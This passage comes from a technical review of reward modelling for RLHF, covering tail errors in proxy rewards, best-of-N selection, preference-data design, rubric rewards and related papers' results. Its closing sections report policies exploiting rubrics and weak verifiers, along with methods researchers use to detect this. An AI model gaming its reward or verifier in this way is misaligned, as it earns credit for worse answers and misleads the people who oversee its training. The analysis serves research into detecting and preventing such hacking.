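The density does not depend on which response has which rank, so the policy's KL divergence depends only on $\beta$ and is the same for a perfect proxy as for a badly wrong one. For small $\beta$, the divergence is close to $\log(1/\beta)-1$.

Errors affect quality through the true rank of the response at each proxy rank. If $g(u)$ is that true rank, the average true rank of the trained policy's responses is

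$$W=\int_0^1 g(u)\,w(u)\,du$$

$W$ is also the win rate, the chance that a response from the trained policy beats a random one from the base policy. The weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with rank. At $\beta=0.1$, it is 134 times as large at the 99th percentile as at the median, so an error of a given size does 134 times as much damage at the 99th percentile.

Zhang and colleagues plot the win rate against the divergence for several kinds of error. In "top c% wrong", the proxy reverses the order of the best c% of responses and ranks the rest correctly. In "worst c% wrong", it reverses only the worst c%. They report that errors at the top look tolerable at small divergence, but the win rate collapses as the divergence grows. If the proxy ranks only the top 10% correctly, the win rate still quickly approaches the optimum at moderate divergence. With the top 40% ranked correctly, it is near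 the optimum.

We can use the formula to quantify these patterns. The last row adds an error that the paper does not plot, in which the best 1% and the worst 1% of responses trade places.

| Proxy's errors | Win rate at 1.3 nats (β = 0.1) | At 2.5 nats (β = 0.03) | At 3.6 nats (β = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Worst half reversed | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Top 10% reversed | 89% | 92% | 91% |
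| Top 10% correct, the rest reversed | 64% | 94% | 99% |
| Best 1% and worst 1% swapped | 81% | 69% | 36% |

As Zhang and colleagues argue, reversing the order of the worst half of responses barely lowers the win rate. But "collapse" overstates the effect of a small error at the top. With the top 10% reversed, the win rate peaks at about 92.5% and then falls slowly towards 90%, because the response that the proxy ranks highest is actually at the 90th percentile. In general, the win rate tends to $1-c$, where $c$ is the share reversed at the top. It falls to 50% only if the proxy reverses the entire top half.

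The win rate understates the loss because it depends only on ranks. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and training moves the policy 5.9 nats. A perfect proxy then raises average quality to about 3.2 standard deviations above the base policy's mean, while a proxy that reverses the order of the top 10% raises it to only about 1.3. The win rates are 99.9% and 90%, which makes the gap look modest. A trainer who cares about the difference between a sound career list and an outstanding one therefore has more reason to worry about errors among the best responses than the win rate suggests.

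The swapped row shows a worse danger. The proxy ranks almost all responses correctly, yet at 3.6 nats the trained policy loses to the base policy nearly two times in three, because most of its responses come from the worst 1%. Under the theorem's assumptions, this cannot happen with a proxy that ranks the top correctly, since excellent responses already fill the top ranks. But a real reward model can order every pair of excellent career lists correctly and still give its highest score to a page of flattery. Comparisons between excellent and great lists would not reveal this error, so the training data also need bad responses that the reward model tends to overrate.

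### How deep the tail goes

For small $\beta$, the share of the trained policy's output that comes from the top fraction $c$ of the base policy's output, as ranked by the proxy, is about $1-e^{-c/\beta}$. Setting $c=\beta$ gives 63%, and $c=3\beta$ gives 95%. The divergence therefore tells us roughly where the trained policy's responses will lie:

| KL divergence | 63% of responses come from | 95% come from | Average draws for one response in the 63% slice |
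|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 nats | the top 10% | the top 30% | 10 |
| 3.6 nats | the top 1% | the top 3% | 100 |
| 5.9 nats | the top 0.1% | the top 0.3% | 1,000 |

The policy at $\beta$ closely resembles best-of-$N$ with $N=1/\beta$. Both have nearly the same divergence, and both put 63% of their output in the top $1/N$ of responses.

At 1.3 nats, the relevant examples are easy to get, since it takes ten draws on average to get a response in the top 10% and two and a half to get one in the top 40%. If a correct ranking of the top 10 to 40% is nearly sufficient, a trainer can sample the examples from the base policy, and the theorem doesn't require any other source. Getting the examples becomes difficult at 5.9 nats, where the trained policy mostly produces responses that the base policy gives once in a thousand draws. A correct ranking of the top 10% must then include the order within the top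 0.1%, and only one in a hundred of the responses drawn from the top 10% falls in that range.

The measured divergence can exaggerate the depth. Suppose one in ten lists from the base model opens with a greeting, and every list from the trained policy does. The divergence is then 2.3 nats, but the lists may be no better. The table assumes that all of the divergence comes from a shift towards higher-scoring responses, so a real policy with the same divergence may stay much closer to ordinary output.

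The argument so far uses "excellent" to mean in the top fraction of the base policy's responses. Suppose it instead means meeting the careers adviser's fixed standard, and the base policy does that once in a million lists. Then mild optimization will not produce such lists, and a reward model trained on the base policy's ordinary output will have had none in its training data.

### Picking the best needs a good judge

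If the trainer uses an existing reward model to pick the best of a hundred lists, that model must already score the best lists accurately, which is the ability the trainer wants the new reward model to have.

If an imperfect scorer's scores and the lists' true quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.7, the highest-scoring of 100 lists averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in score but only about 1.8 in quality. Fewer than a quarter of the lists picked this way belong to the true top 1%. A new reward model trained to treat them all as excellent would learn the old scorer's mistakes.

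In that example, more draws still raise the average quality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse what happens when the scorer's errors can be larger on rare responses. They measure the scorer's error $\varepsilon$ as the root-mean-square gap between score and true reward, averaged over draws from the base policy. If rewards run from 0 to 1, best-of-$N$ falls short of a good target policy by at most about

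$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. $C$ is the coverage coefficient for the prompt, measured against that target, and $C/N$ again reflects the risk of drawing no good response. The term $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ grows because best-of-$N$ can multiply the probability of a response by up to $N$, and can therefore multiply the average squared error by as much.

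With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, both terms equal 0.1 at $N=100$. At $N=10{,}000$ the coverage term has dropped to 0.001, but the error term has reached 1, the entire range of the reward. This is a worst-case bound, and most scorers will do better. But Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall grows with the square root of $N$, so no general proof can rule out such growth.

A scorer can have an average error of only 0.01 over ordinary draws and still make large errors on rare responses. If one career list in a thousand is of some unusual kind, the scorer can be wrong by 0.3 on every such list and still have a root-mean-square error of 0.01. With a few thousand draws, best-of-$N$ will probably encounter at least one of these lists, and may well select it if the scorer overrates it.

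Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can do for a rare response. It gives each candidate a weight of

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score and $\lambda$ is set so that the weights average 1. It then samples a response with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose ten career lists score 0.9, 0.6 and, for the other eight, 0.3. With $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda$ comes out at 0.29. The top list gets 61% of the probability, the second 31%, and the others 1% each, whereas best-of-10 would always return the top list.

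With these settings, even a perfect score of 1 multiplies a response's base probability by only about seven. A bizarre kind of list that makes up one in a thousand draws can therefore never exceed 0.7% of the output. The same limit applies to an excellent list that is equally rare. A smaller $\beta$ would raise the limit for both, because the method cannot distinguish them.

Huang and colleagues prove that with the right $\beta$, the shortfall is at most about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and that no method that only samples and scores responses can improve on this in general, except by a constant factor. In the example above, this bound is 0.03, compared with a shortfall of about 0.1 for best-of-$N$ at its best setting. Once $N$ is large enough, drawing more samples cannot raise the shortfall above the bound. Choosing the right $\beta$ requires knowing the coverage and the scorer's error, so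 in practice a trainer has to tune it.

They tested both methods with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and scorers of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, using 8,192 draws per problem for best-of-$N$. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, best-of-$N$ with the weakest scorer lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy, while InferenceTimePessimism barely changed it. With the strongest scorer, best-of-$N$ improved accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error. Over-optimization by selection is therefore a problem with a weak scorer, but with a good scorer best-of-$N$ can still improve on the base policy after thousands of draws, at least on problems with a single correct answer.

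A reward model trained on pairs may rank every list of responses correctly and still not show when all of them should be rejected. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let labellers reject every response shown, and train the reward model so that a score above zero means a response is better than choosing none. In their experiment on film-review sentiment, the number of unacceptable responses that ordinary best-of-$N$ let through more than doubled as $N$ rose from 1 to 32. With the new scores and a stricter threshold, failures fell by 70%. The test is small, but recording rejections is an easy way to give a reward model something of a fixed standard. For the career prompt, the adviser could reject a whole batch of platitudes instead of choosing one of them.

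### What best-of-N comparisons teach

Human judges can break the circle because they do not rely on the reward model. A trainer can draw $N$ responses, have people choose the best, and pair it with one of the others. Increasing $N$ raises the quality of the winner, which should help the trainer get data from the tail, but *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that it also has a drawback.

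Their exact results cover a simplified version in which the losing response is a fresh random draw. With unlimited data, the reward model then learns

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

For a response at rank $u$, this is $(N-1)\log u$ plus a constant, so the learned reward puts all responses in the right order. The gap between any two scores grows with $N$. When a pair contains one list from the 90th percentile and one from the 99th, the better list wins 52% of the time at $N=2$ and 81% at $N=16$. Larger gaps make the correct order easier to learn from a limited number of pairs.

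Even so, an $N$ of 16 helps little in the far tail. A list at the 99.9th percentile beats one at the 99th only 53% of the time at $N=16$, and 71% at $N=100$. In the versions that trainers use, both responses come from the same batch, so the winner is always the better one. But pairs from the far tail remain scarce, because a batch of 16 seldom contains a list from the top 0.1%.

A larger $N$ makes the comparisons less varied. With two draws per prompt, a quarter of all pairs compare two responses from the worse half of the output. With 16 draws, such a pair arises only if all 16 fall in the worse half, which happens once in 65,536 batches. Almost every comparison then involves a response near the top, and very few compare two mediocre responses. Pukdee and colleagues call this a loss of connectivity, and show that it can make the learned scores less reliable on pairs that are rare in the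 data.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem suggests that much of this loss is harmless, since errors in the lower half barely affect the trained policy. A loser chosen at random is also often a poor response, so the reward model still learns that poor responses lose to good ones.

Variety mattered a great deal in a synthetic test. With 8,192 or more pairs, $N=2$ was at least as accurate as larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to ten percentage points more accurate than $N=8$. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the reward model orders correctly. The test pairs came evenly from the whole range of responses, so mistakes about poor responses lowered accuracy as much as mistakes about good ones.

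Pukdee and colleagues also worked with real text. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, generated responses with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and used a strong reward model as the source of truth. In this test, a larger $N$ helped when pairs were few, and the advantage shrank as pairs were added, but $N=2$ never pulled ahead. The reward model was equally accurate after 2,048 pairs at $N=16$ and 8,192 pairs at $N=2$:

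| | $N=16$ | $N=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Responses generated | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Comparisons needed to find the winners | 30,720 | 8,192 |

From results like these they conclude that trainers should use a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when labels are plentiful. The advice for scarce labels depends on the claim that a knockout tournament finds the best of $N$ in about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. Every response except the winner must lose once, so a tournament always takes $N-1$ comparisons. With 16 responses, that means 15 comparisons over four rounds. If people compare responses two at a time, the $N=16$ dataset takes nearly four times as much judging as the $N=2$ dataset and twice as much generation, for the same accuracy.

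The advice can still hold if a labeller can quickly pick the best of 16 responses. Pukdee and colleagues mention images, where this is plausible. For career lists, the labeller has to read all 16, and a trainer who has paid for 15 comparisons would waste most of them by keeping only one as training data.

They also tested whether a reward model improves when its training responses come from a particular quality range. They made responses in a chosen score band more or less common, built pairs from the altered pool with $N=4$, and measured accuracy on three tasks: safety, school mathematics and general helpfulness. Adding high-scoring responses lowered accuracy on all three. On the safety task, adding low-scoring responses helped most.

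Their explanation is that a reward model learns to separate two responses more easily when many training responses fall between them in quality. On the mathematics task, the wrong answers in the test pairs scored about 15 on average and the right answers about 25, and most of the model's responses already scored near 25. Including more of the highest-scoring responses left fewer between those two averages, which was the gap the test measured.

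The apparent conflict with the advice to focus on the tail may arise because the two groups use the reward model for different purposes. Pukdee and colleagues score it on fixed test pairs, many of which separate bad responses from acceptable ones. They do not train a policy against it, and they leave open how their findings apply when someone does. A reward model could lose accuracy on their test and still be a better guide for a policy that has stopped producing bad responses. Their results do show that excellent examples can't simply replace ordinary ones. A trainer who discards the mediocre career lists may get a reward model that is worse at recognizing them.

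### Errors that help training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a policy can learn faster from a reward model that makes certain errors than from a more accurate one. They study policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for reinforcement fine-tuning, which raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average.

In the simplest version of their model, the policy keeps a number called a logit for each response, and a higher logit means a higher probability. During training, each logit changes at the rate

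$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\,\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. A response that is already common therefore rises faster than a rare one with a similar reward. Suppose a decent list has a probability of 10% and a reward of 0.8, an excellent list has a probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, and everything else gets −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The decent list's logit starts rising about 89 times as fast as the excellent list's.

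Soon the policy writes the decent list nearly every time, and its average reward is close to 0.8. The excellent list earns only 0.2 more and is now rarer than before, so learning almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. If the reward model wrongly gives the decent list −1, the error helps, because the policy then learns to write the excellent list without first stalling on the decent one.

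They found a similar effect with real language models. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two formatting instructions, one of which was sometimes much easier to satisfy than the other. When each satisfied instruction earned half a point, the model could learn only the easier one. When only full compliance earned a point, it could learn both. But in some cases the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed.

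A wrong score does little harm if it is below the policy's average and the response is not the best one, because such a response will not gain probability anyway. Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable responses have a negligible effect over a limited period of training. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who put the greatest weight on errors in the low-probability tail.

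The theorem of Zhang and colleagues describes the ideal end point of training, where exponential weighting may already have made rare responses common. Shang and colleagues describe the path towards it, along which the probability below which errors are negligible shrinks exponentially with training time. A short run may never produce the career lists on which the reward model is badly wrong, while a long run may produce little besides them. A trainer who plans a short run therefore has less reason to collect examples from the far tail.

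The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a neural network. The team therefore tested the practical implications by training four language models with 13 reward models each, using scores from a further reward model as the true reward. They compared the gain in true reward with each reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response. They also tried a modified measure that does not penalize errors when the wrongly preferred responses score below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help.

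### How trainers test reward models

The standard tests nevertheless measure accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The test covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the reward model prefers every right answer to every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The best reward model in the comparison scored 84% overall, but only 66% on precise instructions.

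The scores predict some uses well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the results and the models' scores on their test. However, the best of 16 is on average only at the 94th percentile of the policy's output, so even this experiment provides little evidence about the top 1%. The benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model can tell right responses from wrong ones, so a model could pass without being able to tell an excellent career list from a great one.

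Benchmark scores were much less informative about the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, an imitation-trained model called Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Poor reward models gave poor results, but among reward models built from the same line of models as the policy, those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced almost equally good policies.

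A mismatch between reward model and policy mattered more than that 18-point difference. Results dropped when the reward model and policy were trained on prompts from different collections, and they dropped most when the reward model was built from a different post-trained model than the policy. Some of the benchmark's top-scoring reward models, which were built from Llama Instruct models, often failed to improve the Tulu policy at all, even though Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pre-trained base.

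## Can the excellent examples come from a stronger model?

Suppose the careers adviser's standard is four standard deviations above the average of the base policy's lists. The base policy then needs about 32,000 draws to meet it once, while a stronger model whose average list is at that standard needs about two. Even if each draw from the stronger model takes a hundred times as much compute, the total compute is about 1/160 of what the base policy needs, and the adviser has far fewer lists to read.

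Excellent examples can come from a stronger model only if the developer has access to one. A developer training the strongest model available has no such model, but it can let its own model think at length or rewrite its drafts, as Zhang and colleagues mention.

The risk is that the reward model is trained on one model's responses and then used to score another's. If each training pair sets a stronger model's list against one from the base policy, the reward model can often predict the winner from style alone. Suppose the stronger model wins 95% of the pairs and always uses headings, which the base policy never does. A reward model that only checks for headings can reduce its average loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.20. It has learned nothing about careers, and a policy trained against it will learn to write headings.

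Taking both responses from the stronger model removes that cue, but the pairs then can't teach the value of a quality that all of its responses share. If all of its lists attach a first step to each idea, no pair ranks a list with first steps above one without them. The reward model may then give no credit for first steps, which the base policy's lists often lack. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly argues that a reward model's benchmark accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading, because during training it scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts.

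### The test with health prompts

In an appendix to *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues report a test of examples from a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 5,000 health prompts, they drew one pair of responses from Gemini and one pair from the base policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. GPT-4.1 chose the better response in each pair. They then trained three reward models, one on the base policy's pairs, one on Gemini's pairs and one on both, and used each to train the base policy.

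GPT-4.1 compared responses from the resulting policies with those from Qwen3-8B, the fully post-trained version of the same model. The team also tested the policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians.

| Training | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base policy) | 10.8% | 0.1721 |
| Imitation of Gemini's responses | 25.8% | 0.3094 |
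| Reward model from base-policy pairs | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Reward model from Gemini pairs | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Reward model from both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

The Gemini pairs produced a worse policy than the base policy's own pairs on both measures, but still doubled the untrained policy's win rate. Plain imitation of Gemini did about as well as reinforcement learning with the on-policy reward model. The paper's main results give imitation a HealthBench score of 0.2999, with the same win rate, so differences of about 0.01 on HealthBench may mean little.

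When the two sets were combined, the win rate rose but the HealthBench score did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Gemini pairs taught the reward model superficial features that AI judges favor. They may be right, but the combined set also had twice as many pairs, and they report no run with 10,000 on-policy pairs. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so the pairs could not directly teach the reward model to prefer Gemini's style. With 1,000 test prompts, the 3.9-point gain in win rate is also only about twice its standard error.

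All three reward models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the policy was a Qwen model. Malik and colleagues found that such mismatches can hurt performance, so training a Qwen reward model on either set might have worked better.

The experiment also omits a reward model trained on the best of many draws from the base policy, an option the paper rejects as too inefficient. A modest version would have been feasible. The top two of 16 draws are on average at the 94th and 88th percentiles of the base policy's output. Drawing 16 responses to each of 5,000 prompts takes 80,000 draws, half the 160,000 used in the reinforcement learning that followed, which drew 16 rollouts per prompt and went through the prompts twice.

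Finding the top two of 16 responses takes up to 18 comparisons per prompt, so labelling would have taken up to 90,000 calls to GPT-4.1 instead of 5,000. Getting a pair from the top 1% for every prompt would take a million draws, about six times as many as the training run used, and far more judging. The experiment therefore shows that 5,000 borrowed pairs were worse than 5,000 ordinary on-policy pairs, but not that the base policy could not have supplied better ones.

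### Reweighting the pairs a trainer already has

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to correct a reward model for the difference between the responses it learned from and those it has to score. A reward model that cannot perfectly represent people's preferences learns the approximation that works best for its training responses. When the policy changes, a different approximation becomes best, and training on more data from the old policy will not produce it.

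Their method retrains the reward model on the same labelled pairs, but gives each pair the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ the policy that wrote the pair. If the current policy is ten times as likely to write the winning list and three times as likely to write the losing one, the pair counts 30 times. The method needs no new responses or labels.

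In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, another reward model provided the ground-truth judgments. Two rounds of retraining raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% for a 1-billion-parameter model, and from 64.9% to 79.8% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three points.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the weights. Ackermann and colleagues also reset the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy at each stage, which lets the policy move further from the base. In a single run with the smaller model, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To keep the weights stable, they also raised each one to the power of 0.001, so even a pair that the current policy is $10^{40}$ times as likely to write counts only about 10% more than an unweighted pair.

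Reweighting would be harder still with responses from a stronger model. The trainer must know the probability that the stronger model gave to each response, which closed commercial models generally do not reveal. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove also grows in proportion to the largest weight. For typical reward models, a maximum weight ten times as large requires about a hundred times as many pairs for the same guarantee. Excellent responses that are rare in the data but common under the new policy get the largest weights, so the trainer still needs many more pairs when such responses are rare.

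### Millions of borrowed pairs

Off-policy preference data can work well if there is enough of it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after curation. They used these to train eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using the ordinary pairwise loss. One of the 8-billion-parameter models came first in Malik and colleagues' comparison. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score across seven benchmarks than the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters.

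To curate the collected data, people first checked a small set of pairs using search engines and other tools. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model, found the checked pairs on which it was wrong or unsure, and retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each from the unchecked pool. Language models labelled these, guided by human-labelled examples in the prompt. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the rest of the curation involved no people.

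Zhang and colleagues acknowledge such work and say that borrowed pairs might generalize at a much larger scale. 26 million pairs is 5,200 times the number of Gemini pairs in their experiment. Mixing pairs from many sources probably also makes any single model's style a poor predictor of which response wins.

Most of this success is on benchmarks that score a reward model on fixed responses. Malik and colleagues found that these scores weakly predict results in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues note that specialized fields such as health care rarely have millions of pairs.

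### How a rubric scores a response

Their own solution is to use the stronger model's responses to write down what an excellent response contains. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check independently. Rubrics come from education, where teachers mark essays against such lists.

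In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 reads a prompt and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. The instructions ask it to test one thing per criterion and to include the information needed to check it. "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is acceptable, but "mentions the capital of Canada" is not. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checks a response against each criterion. The rubric reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

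$$r=\frac{w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\dots+w_mv_m}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_m}$$

where $m$ is the number of criteria, $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 otherwise.

For the career prompt, a rubric might give three points for including a first step with every idea, two for considering exhaustion, and one for a realistic time frame. A list would score 4 out of 6 if it had the first steps and the time frame but ignored exhaustion. Headings would earn no points, even if every list used to write the rubric had them. This is why Zhang and colleagues expect rubrics to make better use of responses from a stronger model.

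An initial rubric often fails to separate two strong responses. Zhang and colleagues give a medical example in which a girl has repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, a history of using decongestants, chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro both named the likely cause, a clot in the large vein behind the eyes. The initial rubric had nine criteria worth 20 points in total. Both responses met every criterion except the one for advising the patient to seek care, so they tied at 18.

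GPT-4.1 then received both responses and the rubric, with instructions to revise the rubric so that it would distinguish between good responses. The new version had 12 criteria worth 27 points. One criterion gave points for calling for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, and another for noting that other nerves might be affected. The verifier found that the first response met both of these criteria and the second met neither. The first response won by 25 points to 22.

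The example also shows how much the result depends on the verifier. The verifier gave the first response one point for mentioning other nerves and three for explaining the pain and the decongestants, but the response as printed does none of these. Without those four points, it would lose 21 to 22. The paper seems to print condensed responses, so the originals may have earned the points.

The full procedure repeats this step. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues collect a pool of responses from strong models, score them with the current rubric, and give the top two to GPT-4.1 to revise the rubric again. The most varied pool had 16 responses per prompt from a group of leading models. The excellent responses are used only to improve the rubric. During training, the verifier scores the policy's own rollouts.

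### What refinement gained

Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics refined with "good" responses from a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rubrics refined with "great" responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tested four rounds of refinement, with and without the more varied pool. The table gives the health results, then how accurately each rubric predicted GPT-4.1's preferences between two responses from a strong model (Qwen3-8B) and between two from the weaker base policy.

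| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.3004 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.2912 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.3163 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.3348 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.3513 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The initial rubric gave a lower win rate than the reward model trained on on-policy pairs and about the same HealthBench score. Refining the rubric with one pair of great responses raised its win rate to match the reward model's, but only repeated refinement with great responses beat the reward model on both measures.

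The pattern held in other fields. On finance prompts, the win rate rose from 37.2% with the initial rubric to 49.6% with the diverse one. On general prompts it rose from 31.3% to 39.7%, although imitating Gemini reached 35.9%. In longer training runs, policies trained with the initial rubric or a single pair peaked early and then got worse from over-optimization. Policies trained with the diverse rubric also declined, but much later.

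These results support using great responses to write rubrics. They are weaker evidence that rubrics make better use of such responses than reward models do. The reward model had 8 billion parameters and learned from one choice per prompt. The rubric contained everything GPT-4.1 had written about what a good medical response should include, and GPT-4.1-mini, a capable commercial model, then checked every rollout against it. The reported comparisons include no run in which GPT-4.1-mini scored the rollouts without a rubric, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the stronger grader.

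GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that disagreement between two judges would not affect the comparison between rubrics. But the win rate then partly measures how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores on HealthBench, an outside check, improved too, though HealthBench also grades responses against a list of criteria.

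### Does accuracy in the tail explain the gain?

According to Zhang and colleagues' theory, refinement should work by making the reward more accurate among the best responses. Accuracy on strong pairs did rise from 40.3% to 49.2% with four great pairs. Both figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing because ties counted as errors.

Counting ties this way makes the rise hard to interpret, because the score could have risen this much without the rubric getting any better at choosing between the responses it separated. If the initial rubric tied on 30% of pairs, it was right on 58% of the others. A refined rubric that tied on only 15% of pairs and was still right on 58% of the others would score 49%. Fewer ties still help training, because the policy can't learn from responses with equal scores.

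The diverse rubric gave the best policy in every field but was slightly less accurate on strong pairs than the non-diverse one (47.9% against 49.2%), which the theory does not predict. With 1,000 test pairs, that difference is within the margin of error, so it does not refute the theory. The diverse rubric was the most accurate on weak pairs. Across the five rubrics, the health win rate has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on strong pairs and 0.85 with accuracy on weak pairs, but five data points are too few to tell these correlations apart.

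One comparison does support the theory. A great pair produced a better policy than a good pair, even though the good pair improved accuracy on weak responses more.

The strong pairs are also ordinary responses from Qwen3-8B, a better model than the base policy, rather than samples from the tail that the theorem describes. They are therefore "excellent" by something closer to a fixed standard. Even the best trained policy beat Qwen3-8B only about one time in three, which suggests that most of its responses were below that level. The test therefore does not measure how well the rubrics rank the base policy's own best 10% or 1%.

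### How policies exploit rubrics

A rubric specifies precisely what earns points, and the policy can earn them without writing better responses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that the weighted sum lets points on one criterion make up for a failure on another. In the medical example, the second response could leave out the antibiotics, add a line of advice to seek care, and still score 22 out of 27. One remedy is to group criteria so that a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

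The verifier can also make mistakes that the policy learns to trigger. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026), which shares three authors with *Chasing the Tail*, measured this with a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three models rejected.

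That share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical prompts when GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They counted partly met criteria as fully met, credited points that the response only implied, or accepted text that was only roughly on topic.

Wrong credits also affected scores on an outside test, HealthBench. The policy trained with the weak verifier reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but nothing in its training reward indicated that training should stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning signal that doesn't require the panel. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap between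 the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In all four main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes cannot penalize a flaw the rubric omits. After the medical run with the strong verifier, the same three panel models compared the trained policy with the model it had started from. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the responses gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness.

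This is probably because it's easier to list what a response should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. The evidence is a correlation from one training run per setting, so it doesn't prove the cause. For the career prompt, such a rubric would keep rewarding a policy for adding ideas, each with its first step, even after the list became too long for anyone to want to read.

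This result makes HealthBench a weaker check on *Chasing the Tail*. About three quarters of its weight also rewards presence, and the score kept rising in the strong-verifier run even though the panel preferred the starting model's responses overall. The win rate is better evidence because GPT-4.1 chose the winners without seeing the rubric and was told to ignore length. The starting models also differed. Zhang and colleagues began with a base policy that won only 10.8% of its comparisons, while Mahmoud and colleagues began with a model that had already learned to follow instructions and so had more room to get worse.

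Exploitation is hard to study in ordinary training because several faults in the judge can act at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore build known biases into the judge and see when the policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler check for real runs. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same responses as the training judge, and a growing gap between their scores is a sign of exploitation.

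### Repairing rubrics with bad responses

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for these weaknesses before training starts. In one example, a rubric checks only whether the response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response can earn full marks even if it places Paris in Asia.

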